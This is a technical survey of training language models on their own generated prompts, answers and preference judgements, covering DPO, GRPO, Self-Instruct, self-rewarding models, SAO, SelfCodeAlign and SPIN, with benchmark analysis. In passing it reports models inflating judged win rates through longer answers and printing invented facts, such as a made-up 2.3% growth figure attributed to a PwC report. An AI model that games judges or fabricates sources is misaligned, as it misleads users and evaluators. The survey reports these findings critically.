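# Self-generated training data for aligning language models and what benchmark gains show

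## What self-generated training data is and how it is used

Self-generated training data is text that a language model writes and that developers then use to train the same model or its next version. The text can be prompts, answers to prompts, or judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use this data in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. They usually support these methods with benchmark scores showing that the model solves more problems from a fixed test set in coding, mathematics or instruction following after the training than before.

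### Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) writes this as $p(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$, the probability of the $n$-th token of an answer given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the most probable token is almost always drawn. At higher values, the same prompt can produce a different answer on each run, and most of the methods below depend on that variety.

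Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which has knowledge but tends to continue a text rather than answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

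Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect demonstrations, which are answers that show the wanted behaviour and usually come from people, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. The loss for one answer is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_n \log p_\theta(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the pressure falls on tokens the model did not expect. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote the answer. A developer can replace the human text with the model's own answers, after throwing out the bad ones, and leave the rest of the procedure alone.

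### KL divergence in two directions

Other methods match whole distributions instead of single tokens, or limit how far training may move a model from its starting point. Both need a measure of the gap between two distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are the same, and otherwise its value depends on their order. Suppose a target $P$ gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the model $Q$ gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence, $KL(P \| Q)$, is 1.61, and the reverse divergence, $KL(Q \| P)$, is 0.64. As the model's probability for the second token shrinks towards zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, while the reverse divergence approaches 0.69. Minimizing forward KL therefore pushes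 a model to cover everything the target does, whereas minimizing reverse KL lets it concentrate on one kind of output the target produces and drop the others.

SFT minimizes forward KL, with the training text as the target. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher model's predictions. Forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which leads a small student to give probability to text the teacher would hardly ever write. However, when Agarwal and colleagues switched from forward to reverse KL, their students' outputs became less diverse.

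### Preference pairs and DPO

A demonstration contains only a good answer, while a preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which answer is marked as better, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

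Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They began from the goal RLHF already had: maximise the reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as SFT left it. For that goal one can write down the best possible model $\pi$ exactly, as the reference model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Turned around, the equation gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. Let $s(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ be the part that remains, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and both probabilities are those of the answer $y$ given the prompt. The DPO loss for one pair is then

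$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each update pushes the probability of the better answer up and that of the worse answer down, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, it can fall even when the better answer becomes less probable, as long as the worse answer's probability falls more. In the standard pipeline, the model writes both answers and people only mark which is better, so "human preference data" of this kind is already largely self-generated text.

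### Reinforcement learning with a checked reward

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with tests, a verifier can do the marking. A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper), gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes its advantage over the group:

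$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes every token of an answer more or less probable in proportion to its advantage, so bad steps in an answer that ends correctly are reinforced too. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, so GRPO needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Two constraints keep the updates small: a limit on how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in a single update, and a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the baseline that GRPO gets from the group average.

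The GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* took their rewards from a trained reward model. Later work on reasoning models has often based the reward on a direct check of the model's output instead, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Training is on-policy when the answers come from the model as it currently stands, and off-policy when they come from any other source, such as a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Self-generated data is therefore not always on-policy. If a developer samples answers from a model once and then trains it on them for a week, the data is self-generated throughout but on-policy only at the beginning. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that scoring the old answers again does not fix this, because the text still reflects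 what the older model would write.

*DeepSeekMath* directly compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. One run used answers sampled from the initial model, and the other used answers sampled from the model as it trained. The two runs scored about the same early on, but the second later did clearly better on both benchmarks, as one would expect if the difference comes from training on an outdated model's answers. The comparison covers only one small model and only mathematics.

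### The five-step loop

The methods share one loop, whatever loss function they use. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by which parts of the process people must keep supplying, and it is useful to ask what people must supply at each step of the loop.

1. Obtain prompts. These can come from existing datasets, from users, or from the model. A model that writes its own prompts still needs something from outside to start from, such as a few examples or an instruction that says what kind of task to invent.

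2. Sample answers. The model can do all of this. Some methods add answers from people or from a stronger model, and others show a copy of the model extra material, such as a worked solution.

3. Select or score. A program can run tests or compare a final answer with a stored one; a reward model or a stronger model can grade; the model can grade itself or take a vote among its own answers. The program looks independent of people, but somebody had to supply the stored answer or the tests, and Yang and colleagues accordingly count such training as human supervision of each task. A loop can run with no outside evidence at all here. Nothing in it then separates a correct answer from a mistake that the model makes consistently.

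4. Update the model, by SFT, DPO, GRPO or distribution matching. This step consumes no new data. People choose the loss, the reference model and the moment to stop.

5. Measure. The test problems and the standard for judging them have to come from outside the loop, since a test that the model wrote and graded would share its blind spots.

In papers, the term "self-improving" usually refers to the second step. Outside help tends to come in the first and third steps, which can differ completely between two methods with the same label.

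### Why developers use it

Cost is one reason to use model-generated labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label costs \$0.06 from a language model and \$0.67 from a person. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's rate of \$0.11 per 50 words and an average item length of 304 words. It excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts. Lambert's more recent figures are a dollar or more for a human label and under a cent for a model's, though he does not think that model feedback fully replaces human data.

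The technical reason is exposure bias. During SFT the model always predicts the next token of well-written text by somebody else, but in use it must continue its own text. Once it makes an error, it faces a context unlike anything in its training, which makes another error more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) takes a bound on this effect from research on imitation learning. If a model errs at an average rate $\epsilon$ per token on good text, its total error over $T$ tokens of its own text lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. At one error per thousand tokens, a thousand-token answer would contain one error in the best case and a thousand in the worst.

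They then measured where a small model, GPT-2, falls between those limits when completing Wikipedia passages. Accumulated error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. Always choosing the most probable token gave 61% more error than a model without accumulation would make, and ordinary random sampling gave 39% more. These percentages are rough because they used a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 in place of the ideal writer. Other researchers had questioned whether the effect matters much.

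More recent evidence is mixed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3 student trained on a teacher's text. They found that the student's predictions on its own text differ more from its predictions on the teacher's text as the answer gets longer. This shows that the two kinds of text drift apart, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the student makes.

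Training a model on its own output applies corrections where its errors occur, but a person or system must still be able to supply those corrections. Wang and colleagues found that a teacher model gives less useful guidance on a student model's flawed text, because it mostly penalizes the student's tokens without offering a good way to continue. Filtering for correct answers keeps the training text in the model's own style, but discards most of the failed attempts from which it might have learned to recover.

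### History

The approach took shape in 2022, as *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) recounts. Self-Instruct had a model write its own instructions and answers, and STaR repeatedly trained a model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer. Self-rewarding models, which write answers and also judge them, followed in 2024, along with self-play methods such as SPIN, which contrasts human demonstrations with the model's own answers. These methods still relied heavily on outside data and models. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that the self-rewarding method used human-labelled examples, and that SPPO, another 2024 method, took its prompts from existing datasets and its preference labels from external reward models. The most active line of work in 2026 is on-policy self-distillation, in which one copy of the model sees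 privileged information, such as the solution, and guides another copy that does not. Robert and Qader's *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) put the field at more than two hundred works by August.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Many of these papers say that they align a model, which can mean two things. An aligned model may be one that does what the prompt asks in a way the user likes, or one that behaves safely and honestly, which sometimes means refusing the prompt or giving an unwelcome answer. Rafailov and colleagues combine the two when they refer to behaviours that people find "safe and helpful", but their experiments cover the sentiment of generated text, summaries and single-turn dialogue. Earlier work treated the two separately. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first system to learn from AI feedback used human labels for helpfulness and a language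 model's labels for harmlessness. A gain in one sense is not evidence of a gain in the other, and a model that complies more readily may well be less safe.

Coding and mathematics scores measure neither directly. A coding benchmark runs a program against tests, and a mathematics benchmark usually compares a final answer with the right one, so both measure whether the model can solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the difference between ability and behaviour with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its replies. Right-or-wrong scoring can even favour the worse behaviour, because a model that admits it does not know the answer gets zero, while a confident guess might be correct and score higher.

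## Models that write their own prompts, answers and preferences

In some training pipelines, the model does all or nearly all of the first three steps of the loop (prompts, answers and selection). The gains depend heavily on the human-made material the pipeline starts from and on how well the model can judge its own work.

### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. At every step they showed the plain base version of GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool (six written by people, two by the model) and had it add new ones. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks, they had it choose the label before writing the input. When it wrote the input first, its inputs mostly fit one label. For example, it wrote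 mostly grammatical sentences for a task about detecting grammar errors.

A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Other rules removed instructions that mention images and outputs that merely repeat the input. No step checked whether an answer was right. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers examined 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable.

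Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material nevertheless raised its score on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations. The untuned model had failed mainly because it wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should. Training on answers in the right form can correct that even when the answers are wrong. The gain on this benchmark levelled off after a few hundred instructions, as one would expect if the model was mostly learning a format. On 252 new tasks graded by people, the gain levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. Adding more of GPT-3's own text had then stopped helping, but the result improved by another 10% when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3's answers to the same prompts with those of a stronger model.

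### Self-rewarding models

Self-Instruct has no step for ranking answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of instruction following and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the grades, but they kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters had.

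In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The prompts came from a different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose developers had used more than a million human annotations.

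On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues mention as a possible factor in the higher win rate. Answers to AlpacaEval's mathematics and logical reasoning questions did not improve, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

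They also hoped that as the model improved, it would become a better judge and so produce better training data for the next round. The model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds. But the grading examples, which were based on human rankings, had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the judge's improvement came from human input.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *I-SHEEP*, ran a similar loop for up to six rounds. The model wrote prompts and answers, scored them and discarded the weak ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model afresh on the rest. With Qwen-1.5 72B, strict accuracy on IFEval, whose prompts contain constraints that a program can check, rose from 35.7% in round one to 44.6% in round five, then fell to 42.3%. The score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, peaked at 7.97 in round three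 and dropped to 5.45 in round four. The best scores on the two benchmarks therefore came from different models, and the model that did best on IFEval did worse on MT-Bench than the round-one model. A 7B model's score on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 51.0 before training to 45.8, 42.8 and 40.5 after rounds one, two and three.

### Self-Alignment Optimization

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues present Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), a method that uses no human-labelled examples.

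1. Take a persona, such as a political analyst who specializes in El Salvador, and ask the model to guess a prompt that this person might write. Each persona yields one prompt.
2. Sample two answers to the prompt from the same model, at a temperature of 0.6.
3. Show the model both answers and have it rank them by relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity.
4. Train the model on the resulting pairs, 60,000 by default, in a single pass.

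"Fully self-synthetic" describes only the training text. The personas come from Persona Hub, a collection that other researchers built automatically from web data. The starting models are Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already post-trained. SAO therefore improves a working chat model, whereas Self-Instruct had to turn a base model into one.

For the last step Yin and colleagues used SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its loss for a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$ is

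$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. SimPO drops DPO's reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Without the division by length, a long answer would nearly always score lower, since each token adds a negative number. An answer of 200 tokens that average −0.5 has a total of −100, and one of 400 tokens that average −0.4 has a total of −160, although its tokens are individually more probable.

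The margin $\gamma$ sets how far apart the two scores should be. With SAO's values, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$, the two answers above score −5 and −4. If the longer answer is the preferred one, it already leads by 1, but the loss is 2.1, compared with 0.3 without the margin. To reach a lead of 3, the preferred answer's tokens must be about 35% more probable on average than the rejected answer's. Without a reference model, no term in the loss keeps the model close to its starting point, so only the small learning rate and the single pass through the data limit how far it moves.

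| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B-it | With SAO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 51.1 | 69.2 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | 38.1 | 66.0 | 22.6 | 39.0 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 40.8 | 54.3 | 20.6 | 28.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.41 | 8.66 | 7.84 | 7.84 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (average) | 74.28 | 74.41 | 68.19 | 68.20 |

The large gains are on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares two answers to an open-ended request. Average scores barely changed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which consists of six tests with fixed right answers. Yin and colleagues call Gemma's average rise of 0.13 points significant, but they give no estimate of random error. Scores on individual tests moved more, and in both directions. Gemma lost two points on GSM8K and gained 2.6 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common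 falsehoods, while Llama lost 2.1 on the same test.

Keeping the leaderboard average steady still has some value. A version of Gemma trained with SimPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with outside labels, reached a slightly higher length-controlled win rate (72.4%), but its leaderboard average fell to 70.38. Most of that loss came from a 15-point drop on a single test of commonsense sentence completion.

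Gemma's raw win rate rose by 27.9 points, while its length-controlled rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long, rose by 18.1. This suggests that longer answers accounted for roughly ten points of the raw gain. Before training, Gemma's raw rate was 13 points below its controlled rate, which suggests that its answers were shorter than the reference answers and were judged less favorably because of it. After training, the raw rate was 3 points below. Llama's two rates started level, and its raw rate ended almost 6 points above its controlled rate.

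A second round of SAO on Gemma had a more uneven effect. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge, the raw rate rose from 74.1% to 86.5%, while the length-controlled rate rose only about 4 points.

### Where SAO's gain comes from

Yin and colleagues varied one component at a time, using 10,000 prompts and the same Qwen judge. Untrained Gemma had a raw win rate of 39.3% in this setup. Training on identical data gave 49.8% with DPO and 74.0% with SimPO, so the loss function alone made a large difference. A comparison between SAO and an older method that uses DPO therefore reflects differences in the loss as well as the data.

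Self-written prompts beat prompts from UltraFeedback by 72.3% to 55.8%, with the model writing and judging the answers in both cases. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because UltraFeedback includes mathematics and reasoning questions that the model handles badly. If so, self-written prompts help partly because they avoid questions whose answers the model cannot judge. That is an advantage on a chat benchmark, but it leaves the model untrained in its weak areas.

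The choice of judge mattered even more. When Gemma ranked the answers, the trained model won 74.0% of comparisons. The win rate was 68.5% with rankings from GPT-4o-mini, 52.8% with GPT-4o, and 41.4% with ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model. With random rankings it was 8.8%, far below the untrained model's rate, so bad labels under this loss make the model much worse.

It would be surprising if a 9-billion-parameter model were a better judge than GPT-4o, and other results from the same experiments give reason to doubt it. On the length-controlled rate, GPT-4o-mini's rankings did slightly better than Gemma's (71.5% against 70.3%). The answers that Gemma, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o preferred also received almost identical quality scores (9.58, 9.55 and 9.52 out of ten). Gemma's advantage on the raw rate is probably due in large part to its preference for longer answers, but length cannot explain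 all of it, since GPT-4o's rankings still trailed Gemma's by 7 points on the length-controlled rate.

The most informative test had one model write the answers and another judge them. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote and Gemma judged, Gemma reached 72.7% after training on the results, almost as high as with its own answers. When Gemma wrote and Llama judged, Gemma scored 34.4%, lower than before training. In this setting, the gain depended on whose preferences Gemma learned, and it hardly mattered whether Gemma had written the answers itself.

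The evaluation also depends on a judge's preferences, and judges can favour models related to themselves. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated it with three more judges from the Llama and Qwen families. The raw gains persisted, at 27 to 33 points. The length-controlled gains were 10.6 points with Qwen-2.5-72B, 6.1 with Llama-3.1-70B and 4.1 with Llama-3.3-70B. A range of judges prefer SAO's answers, but the size of the length-controlled improvement depends heavily on the judge.

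### What a model can learn from its own judgement

Self-judgement can teach a model something only where its judgements contain information that its usual answers do not. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple case in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. The best model for a DPO-style objective is the old one reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as the previous section explained. With $r = \log \pi_t(y)$, the model after round $t$ is

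$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

so each round makes likely answers likelier. Take $\beta = 1$ and a question on which the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. After one round the split is 69 to 31, and after three it is 96 to 4. If the first answer is right, the model has become much more reliable. If it is wrong, the model has become confidently wrong, by exactly the same steps.

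A written judgement can do better than this, because the model compares complete answers side by side using stated criteria. It may detect that one answer skips half the question, even if it often writes such answers itself. Training on those judgements makes the model produce answers like its better ones more often. The model can check completeness, clarity and relevance by reading the answer, and chat benchmarks largely reward these same qualities.

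Accuracy is harder to judge, because a model that has learned a falsehood is likely to accept it in an answer. Yin and colleagues print Gemma's replies, before and after training, to a question about famous actors who started on Broadway. The first reply names ten people and wrongly gives Meryl Streep a Tony Award. The second names 33 and claims that Emma Stone and Scarlett Johansson made their mark on Broadway before they succeeded in film, although both were film stars years before their Broadway debuts. The second reply looks more complete, and a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge would be unlikely to mark it down. One example can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows how an answer can improve on three of SAO's four criteria without becoming more accurate.

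The same weakness appears in mathematics, because a fluent solution can be wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of the whole.

Weak judges can make a model worse. SAO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's raw win rate from 25.0% to 22.1%, but it raised the smaller Gemma-2-2B's from 41.7% to 49.1%, so size is not the only factor.

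Prompts written by a model can cover too narrow a range. When Yin and colleagues had Gemma write 10,000 prompts without giving it personas, 45.7% were repeats. Four of the five most common were near-identical requests to summarize *Pride and Prejudice*, which together appeared 744 times. With personas, repetition fell to 0.7%, so the variety came largely from a list of personas that other people had compiled. Even a low repetition rate does not show that the prompts cover subjects the model rarely writes about. Wang and colleagues had raised this concern about Self-Instruct, noting that its gains may be concentrated on tasks that are common in the pretraining text and may be small on unusual ones.

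### SelfCodeAlign

Code can avoid some of these problems because a computer can run it. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) filtered 5 million documented Python functions from a public code collection down to 250,000. A base model listed the programming concepts in each function, such as pattern matching or data type conversion, then wrote a new task that used them. It produced several solutions to each task, each with its own tests. A program ran the tests, and the researchers added one randomly chosen passing solution per task to the training set.

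Fine-tuning CodeQwen1.5-7B on 74,000 examples it had generated raised its score on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 45.7% to 67.1%. Training on human-written code changes from GitHub gave 50.6%. The gain on recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench was much smaller, from 19.3% to 22.4%. A likely reason is that HumanEval+ problems, much like the training tasks, involve writing short functions from a description, whereas competition problems require the model to devise an algorithm.

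Deriving tasks from an intermediate list of concepts, rather than directly from the seed functions, raised the HumanEval+ score by about 5 points. Wei and colleagues also trained the model only on solutions that had failed their tests. It still reached 57.9%, against 65.2% with passing solutions from the same smaller pool of seeds, and kept more than half of the gain over the base model. As with Self-Instruct, much of the benefit seems to come from practising the form of the task. Some of the failed solutions may also have been correct, since the model wrote the tests and, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, those can be wrong.

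A model's own data is not always the best. StarCoder2-3B scored slightly higher when trained on its own examples than on Llama-3-8B's (35.4% against 34.1%), but it reached 42.1% with examples from the much stronger DeepSeek-Coder-33B. CodeQwen scored 65.9% when trained on GPT-4o's solutions to CodeQwen's own tasks, solving two fewer problems than when trained on its own solutions. However, GPT-4o's solutions had not gone through the test filter.

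In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) used the pipeline to create preference pairs, each with one passing and one failing solution. Each of five models generated its own pairs and was then trained on the passing solutions with SFT and on the pairs with DPO. The base version of Llama-3-8B improved from 32.3% to 47.6% on HumanEval+. Among the instruction-tuned versions, three of the five models had unchanged scores, one gained 1.9 points, and Llama lost 4.3. Most of what models can learn from this data seems to overlap with what they already learn from ordinary instruction tuning.

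Sivapiran and Uddin also built separate preference pairs for qualities such as readability and style, which an LLM judge scored out of ten. Instruction-tuned Llama improved from 5.42 to 6.53 after DPO, while instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder stayed at about 7.6. The largest relative gain, 75%, came from the base version of CodeLlama-7B, which they trained with another preference method. Its score rose from 0.48 to 0.84.

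## Comparing human demonstrations with the model's own answers

A model that ranks its own answers can learn only from differences it can detect. Human demonstrations avoid this limit because a developer can rank two texts by their source. The developer takes a prompt from an SFT dataset, samples an answer from the model, and marks the demonstration as better than the model's answer, without anyone having to read either text. To turn 50,000 demonstrations into 50,000 preference pairs, the developer only has to run the model.

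Training on pairs of a human demonstration and the model's own answer does more than SFT on the same demonstrations, because it also makes the model less likely to produce specific text it currently tends to write, such as an invented statistic where the demonstrator admits to having no data.

### SPIN

The best-known method of this kind is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has already had SFT and repeats four steps.

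1. Sample an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$ from the latest version of the model, $\pi_t$.
2. Pair it with the demonstration $y$.
3. Train a copy $\pi_\theta$, which starts out identical to $\pi_t$, to minimize the loss below.
4. Replace $\pi_t$ with the trained copy, both as the source of answers and as the reference model.

$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad m = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}$$

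This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer and a reference model that changes every round. The name comes from a game between two versions of the model. The new version has to distinguish demonstrations from the old version's answers, which are meant to pass for demonstrations.

At the start of a round the two versions are identical, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the demonstration by 2 and lowers that of the model's own answer by 3, the margin becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.474. The loss would be the same if the demonstration's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the other answer's by 6.

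### Why training should stop at the demonstrations

Suppose the model's answers follow the same distribution as the demonstrations. Then $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so the margins after any update average zero. Because the loss is convex, its average is lowest when every margin is zero. Margins of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, give losses of 0.474 and 0.974, which average 0.724, while a margin of zero gives 0.693. No update can therefore improve on the current model. Conversely, Chen and colleagues prove that when the two distributions differ, some value of $\lambda$ makes an improvement possible. They conclude that a fixed set of demonstrations limits the performance the model can reach.

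The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the demonstrations' distribution and that each round finds the best possible weights. Even then, a point where training would stop need not be one that it approaches. Under the same assumptions, Chen and colleagues derive the model that each round should produce:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

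where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. With $\lambda = 1$ the model matches the demonstrations after one round. Chen and colleagues mostly used 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. Take a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrations give the first one 60% of the time and the model gives it 50% of the time. The formula puts the next model at 98%, and the round after that sends it to almost zero. Real training doesn't swing like this because it stops long before it reaches the minimum, so SPIN's stability in practice depends on small, limited updates and not on the theorem.

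Another weakness is that the proof averages over all possible demonstrations, while the dataset has only one per prompt. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example for DPO. The reference model splits its probability between two answers, and the first is marked as preferred in the data. The loss reaches its minimum when the second answer's probability falls to zero, even if much of that probability has moved to a third answer that never appears in the data. SPIN's loss has the same problem, although a later round may sample the third answer and lower its probability.

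The demonstration must also be better than the model's answer, but often it is only different. In an example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which is about spreadsheet formulas, the model writes `A1+A2+A3+A4+A5` and the demonstration has `SUM(A1:A5)`. The two always produce the same result, but SPIN penalizes the model's version. *FormulaSPIN* executes the formulas to separate real errors from differences in style. Pairs that differ only in style should become more common as the model improves, and where the model's answer is better than the demonstration, SPIN trains the model in the wrong direction.

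Chen and colleagues describe their demonstrations as human-annotated, but the answers come from UltraChat200k, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced. In their experiments, SPIN could therefore at most match another language model's output. Although SPIN didn't need a stronger model to rank answers, it learned to prefer answers that a stronger model had written.

### SPIN's scores by round

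The starting model was a version of Mistral-7B that the company Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. Chen and colleagues reused 50,000 prompts from the same dataset and tested each round on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard. These are their 2024 results, in percent:

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 | 66.47 |
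| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 | 60.07 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 | 78.06 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 | 37.98 |
| HellaSwag (commonsense completion) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 | 86.17 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 | 59.68 |
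| Reported average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | 64.05 |

TruthfulQA and GSM8K account for more than three quarters of the five-point rise over four rounds. Winogrande and MMLU ended slightly below where they began. The last column adds DPO on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, which helped mainly on TruthfulQA and Winogrande. (The six scores in that column average 64.74, so the reported 64.05 may be a slip.)

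Another pass of ordinary SFT over UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23, which suggests that training on the contrast with the model's own answers got more out of the data than further SFT did. DPO on the GPT-4 pairs without SPIN reached 61.31.

The gain shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. However, they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value after the second round and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the fourth. Both changes keep the model closer to its previous version, so smaller gains would be likely even if the model had more to learn.

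One of their printed examples shows how a model can imitate the form of the demonstrations without adopting their substance. The prompt is about how economic growth in Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration disclaims access to current data and refers the user to official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer opens with a similar disclaimer, but then gives a growth forecast of 2.3% a year and attributes it to a 2019 PwC report.

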